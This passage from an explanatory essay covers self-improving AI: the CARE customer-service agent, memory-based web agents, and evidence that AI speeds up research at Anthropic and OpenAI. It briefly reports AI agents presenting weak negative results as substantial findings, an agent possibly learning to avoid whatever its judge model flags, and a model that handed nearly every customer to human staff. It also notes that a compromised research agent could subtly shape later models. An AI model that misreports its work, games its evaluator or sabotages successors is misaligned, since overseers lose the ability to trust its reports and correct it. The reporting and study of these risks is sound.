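Most ordinary work has no objective as simple as a routine's running time. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a customer-service agent for Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The researchers wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a cheaper model of their own with 31 billion weights. CARE changes the model's weights instead of its code, but it shows what a self-improving agent needs to work with real customers.

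The model first learned from past conversations and then began to handle part of the live traffic. After that, each update started from its own mistakes:

1. An outside model inspects conversations around the clock, and independent reviews confirm the failures.
2. The system works out whether the model, its instructions, a tool or other software caused each failure. Engineers and other staff repair everything except the model.
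3. If the model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation off at the first wrong decision and prepares a verified correction.
4. The model makes that decision again without seeing the correction. The same model also looks at the decision with the correction in view, and training moves the first set of probabilities towards the second.

Finding the first wrong decision is a practical form of credit assignment. Without it, training might punish twenty sensible replies for one mistaken refund.

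A new version must pass several tests before it replaces the old one. It handles simulated conversations, in which software checks whether a refund or cancellation really took place, and the outside model inspects the transcripts. The combined score must at least match the deployed version's. The new version must then do well in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person must approve the release.

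| Measure | Before the five updates | After | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations judged to be failures | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Accuracy in simulation | 93.0% | 94.1% | Higher than 94.1% |
| User satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | +1.7 points | 0 |

Fully replacing GPT-5.4 also cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%.

The agent improved most on the measure closest to its training method. An outside model's inspections supplied the training lessons and were also used to count the remaining failures, so the agent may partly have learned to avoid whatever that model flags. Accuracy in simulation, which relies more on what the software recorded, rose by only 1.1 points. Customers probably did benefit, since user satisfaction rose. However, just before the first update, the model had more confirmed failures than the untrained model it was built from, so some of the improvement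 repaired damage from the initial training.

Other ways of learning from the same corrections failed. Ordinary fine-tuning collapsed during training. Preference optimisation produced a model that immediately passed customers on to human staff and completed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Because an apparently reasonable update can fail this badly, updates need to be checked before release.

Jiang and colleagues describe CARE as recursive but not autonomous. The update procedure did not change between rounds, and they did not test whether an improved model learned more from its next update. By the definition used here, CARE is self-improving but not recursively so.

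### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Many published gains come from a single run of an agent on a single list of tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how much this matters for two systems that improve by writing notes to themselves. Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank saves lessons from successes and failures. The agents did tasks on websites, such as finding a product or managing a software project, and Ye and colleagues repeated each experiment three times.

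Learning made results vary more between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. An agent that learns from its own history can magnify an early accident. In one example, a map website failed to load, so the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path between two points on the globe. The answer was occasionally right by chance, so the agent saved the method and used it on later tasks. Runs that picked up the method early used it more often.

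The order of the tasks mattered even more. WebArena, the study's main benchmark, usually starts with easy tasks, which agents complete about 75% of the time, and moves on to ones they complete less than 40% of the time. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the average score from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In one shuffled order, the score fell to 49.8%, lower than the agent would have scored with no memory.

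Some of the bad lessons came from unclear tasks. In one task, an agent was asked for something to relieve teeth grinding. It was supposed to find a mouth guard in an online shop, but it recommended seeing a dentist. After failing, it made a note to ask for patient details before giving medical advice. Ye and colleagues gave the note-writing model the scoring rules, error messages and clearer instructions. This raised the score in the shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the score of the agent without memory.

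These results do not apply directly to agents that rewrite their code. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent separately, so a bad edit does not automatically affect the next agent, as a bad note can. But the same controls help in judging its claims. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that gain is repeatable, and it remains on tasks outside the search. The gain on SWE-bench is also too large to be noise and carries over to other models. The claim that self-improvement accounts for 11 points of the SWE-bench gain is much less secure, because Zhang and colleagues reported no repeated runs on that benchmark and the baseline cost less than half as much.

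The hyperagents outperformed the original improver across five runs with equal numbers of rounds, on a task they had not practised. This is the best evidence of recursion among these systems, though it covers only one step, from a very weak starting point.

A better model can also make an improved scaffold unnecessary. Ye and colleagues' agent without memory, running on GPT-5-mini, solved 55.3% of a set of WebArena tasks. ReasoningBank had reported 53.9% on the same number of tasks for an agent with all its accumulated lessons and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but they expect tools, outside memory and parallel attempts to remain useful for harder work. To find out which old improvements still help, researchers would have to repeat the search with each new model.

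## AI systems at work on their successors, 2025–2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model without changing the model itself. Building a new model takes a company with researchers, data and many thousands of chips, and by 2025 the leading companies were using their existing models for part of the work. In this case, the system that improves itself is the whole company. Its models, code and training methods can all change, while people still choose the research priorities. The company evaluates the results using both benchmarks and human judgment.

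### How the term widened

In Good's and Yudkowsky's proposals, a single machine made the improvements. By 2026 many people used "recursive self-improvement" to mean any contribution by AI systems to building better ones. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues use this broader sense in their RAND Corporation paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026). They note that several companies say AI writes most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

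Newspapers often use the term in its strict sense. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention.

Economists use "recursive self-improvement" in a third sense, which concerns the size of the effect. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat it as a set of feedback loops and ask whether these are strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

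| Sense | Who uses it | What a company needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to build the next AI | Sarma and colleagues | Some useful contribution by its models |
| The feedback sustains itself | Cunningham and colleagues | Gains that lead to further gains at least as large |
| AI builds its successor alone | The Indian Express | A new model built without human intervention |

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time counts as recursive self-improvement in the wide sense. A company can therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has begun, and listeners may think of Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, the same company can truthfully say that it hasn't begun, as long as people still take part. That can also mislead, because research may speed up a great deal before it is fully automated. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, criticized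 the argument in a February 2026 Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility, though it agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low.

None of these senses requires a swap test, but a company could in principle run one by giving two similar research groups the same unfinished model and the same budget, with an older AI assistant for one group and a newer one for the other. No company appears to have published such a test, so the available evidence is less direct.

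### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's main software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Together, these figures imply that people were writing up to 1.6 times as much code as before, so most of Claude's code added to theirs rather than replacing it.

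More code isn't the same as more research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more. Kwa (2026) argued that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. One such assumption is that

research output = codeˢ × other work¹⁻ˢ

where s is the importance of coding. If s is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. AI-written code may well be longer, which would lower the result. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, with which some of his colleagues disagree.

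In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. By the company's figures, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they may be unreliable. The index also doesn't measure how important the work is. If Claude leads the routine quarter of the research, the rest may be much harder to automate. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extrapolates the company's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027, which assumes the later parts will go as quickly as the first.

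OpenAI said on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In July, OpenAI had advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, which describes its tests and risks, does not mention this.

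The companies report all these figures themselves, and each chooses its own measure. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research is automated, how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. They also consider research agents a security risk, because a compromised agent with access to a laboratory's code, data and models could subtly influence later systems.

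### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs, and they interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on benchmarks, training methods, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

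METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. It worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

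The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR attributed its higher estimate to newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Someone who followed only public releases would have seen less of the acceleration.

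| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or method. With other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate can be as low as 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

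The lower figure with all developers' models also has more than one explanation. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have made unusually slow progress before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later change. However, METR thought AECI might understate the growth in real-world effects.

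Some acceleration seems likely, but a factor of two is much less certain. AECI is also subject to Chalmers' point that a steady rise on one scale can be an acceleration on another. The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, not the ability to design a better model.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the effects of the different causes simply add up, a rate that doubled with AI would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without it. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, and Brinsa reports that one employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

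The 80% figure is a judgment, because nobody can rerun the year without AI. The company's staff and knowledge grew along with its use of AI, and Anthropic's researchers did not agree on how to divide the credit.

A change in method can also speed up AI progress, even if AI systems do none of the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability. On all three, the best fit was a separate, faster trend for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models brought an initial jump in performance and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. AI may have helped to develop them, but the measurements don't show whether it did.

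Karthik Tadepalli has a more specific objection, which concerns the computing that researchers use for experiments. This is different from the compute used to train the final models, which METR ruled out as a cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

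Labour includes work by people and AI. If labour and compute both double, progress is twice as fast, but if only labour doubles, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Tadepalli argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Taking this into account lowers AI's share of the acceleration to under 50%.

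The argument rests on an incentive rather than a record of what the company bought, but it shows that METR's 80% depends on how one assigns the credit. Suppose AI lets researchers write twice as many experiments and the company buys enough chips to run them all. The chips were necessary for the gain, but the company bought them because of AI, so one can reasonably credit the extra progress to either. The difference matters to a regulator because limiting experiment compute would slow the process even if AI had started it.

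METR mainly describes people working faster with AI assistance. It judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to them that such contributions might come soon. METR's account fits the wide sense of recursive self-improvement and rules out the strict one as of October 2026.

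Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

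Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. That is a plausible reason for withholding training methods, but the redactions leave the public with an informed outside opinion instead of the evidence it might have had. METR said this meant relying on its judgment more than would be ideal.

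### Why a 12-fold speed-up need not mean 12-fold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated a factor of about two for the company.

Both figures can be right, because an employee's own work is only part of the process. Suppose a researcher needs 12 hours to prepare an experiment, which then runs for 10 hours, for a total of 22. If AI makes the preparation 12 times as fast, it takes one hour and the total falls to 11, so the experiment is finished in half the time.

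The researcher could prepare other experiments while waiting, but this helps only until the company runs out of chips to run them on. In Greenblatt's model, 12 times as much labour with the same experiment compute would multiply progress by only 12^0.55, or about 3.9.

The extra experiments may also be less useful. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Presumably people had skipped the ideas they thought least promising. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that participants' median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

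The baselines also differ. The employees compared themselves with people who have no AI assistance, while METR compared the company's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when its staff already had some. The polls covered the newest model in October, whereas the 1.9 figure covers a whole year, and that model did not exist for most of it.

There are also reasons to doubt the 12 itself. The staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR considered the result very weak evidence. In the spring, Anthropic made a similar claim, that a model called Mythos made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter interpretation, under which the claim is true only if the company would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee work four hours for each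 actual hour, without AI and without tiring. Those hours would include meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought it very unlikely that the systems were worth that much.

Experiments are better evidence than surveys but have become harder to run. METR had 57 software developers list their tasks in advance, then chose at random which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reported in February that wider use of AI had made such comparisons difficult. For example, developers who rely on agents may leave off their lists the tasks they would least like to do by hand, which are the ones where AI helps most.

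### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

The size of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out precautions for models that pass certain thresholds, including one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

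METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed.

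A measurement with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 cannot show whether a company is above or below 2. In a filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that its acceleration threshold was met, based on expectations about future models. A forecast is a sensible reason to take precautions early, but it does not measure what AI had done by then. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

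Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, and on 30 November he proposed waiting periods. A waiting period that applied only to public releases would do little to slow the feedback inside a company, because its staff can use a new model before anyone else.

### Agents given open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do the part of research that benchmarks don't cover. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one on personas and one on TabPFN, a model for data in tables. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

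The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but tested them on small data sets they made or picked themselves. They presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

The agents also managed their time and money badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with time remaining and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance over dozens of revisions, and raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and could not find a better approach.

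The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because reviewers who don't know a paper's origin can be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. A company can submit many AI-written papers for this kind of review and report only the ones that are accepted.

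The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold to check whether the agent's scaffold had caused the failures, and nearly all of them recurred. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. METR's estimate also covers models that the public has never been able to test.

The result is consistent with METR's finding, because a company can double its pace by having agents do the engineering while people choose what to investigate. But it suggests that agents cannot yet take over whole projects. A figure such as Claude's 26% may therefore rise quickly at first, then more slowly once the only work left is choosing questions and judging results.

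### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A company whose AI doubles its rate of progress is not necessarily in an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues represent AI research as a network of quantities connected by arrows. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

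Suppose that a 10% better model raises the amount of research by 4%, and that 10% more research makes the next model 5% better. The elasticities are 0.4 and 0.5, and their product is 0.2. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. With a product of 1.2, the further gains would be 12%, 14.4% and 17.3%, each larger than the last. Whether the gains shrink or grow is the same question as the one about Good's fourth premise, expressed in quantities that a company could measure.

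Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. After the September version of their paper came out, METR, where Cunningham works, published an assessment that reported no sign of strongly diminishing returns and a significant risk of faster acceleration. These views are compatible, because AI can make a company faster than it would otherwise be while the extra speed still depends on new chips and staff.

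*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while it is below 1, so it can't be inferred from METR's 1.9. Estimating it would require measuring how well improvements carry over into successors, how long each cycle takes and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Some of that information is probably in the material Anthropic redacted.

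Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks measure the relevant abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the real research tasks agents complete are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

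Naam attributes the difference to selection, since a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. METR's own *Notes* support this with a finding from March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used for the Darwin Gödel Machine. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were also warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities of public models were getting harder to measure.

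Naam's comparison weakens forecasts that treat benchmark scores as a measure of real work. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which compares the company with its own past, because progress can be faster than last year and still fall short of a very steep forecast. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

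Peter Bentley's stricter standard, which covers hardware and real-world testing, would exclude all of these companies. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress within 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion. Over a longer period, hardware and real-world testing could matter more, because new chips still need factories and some tests take as long as the work they are meant to predict. Even CARE, a customer-service agent, needed a live trial before each release.
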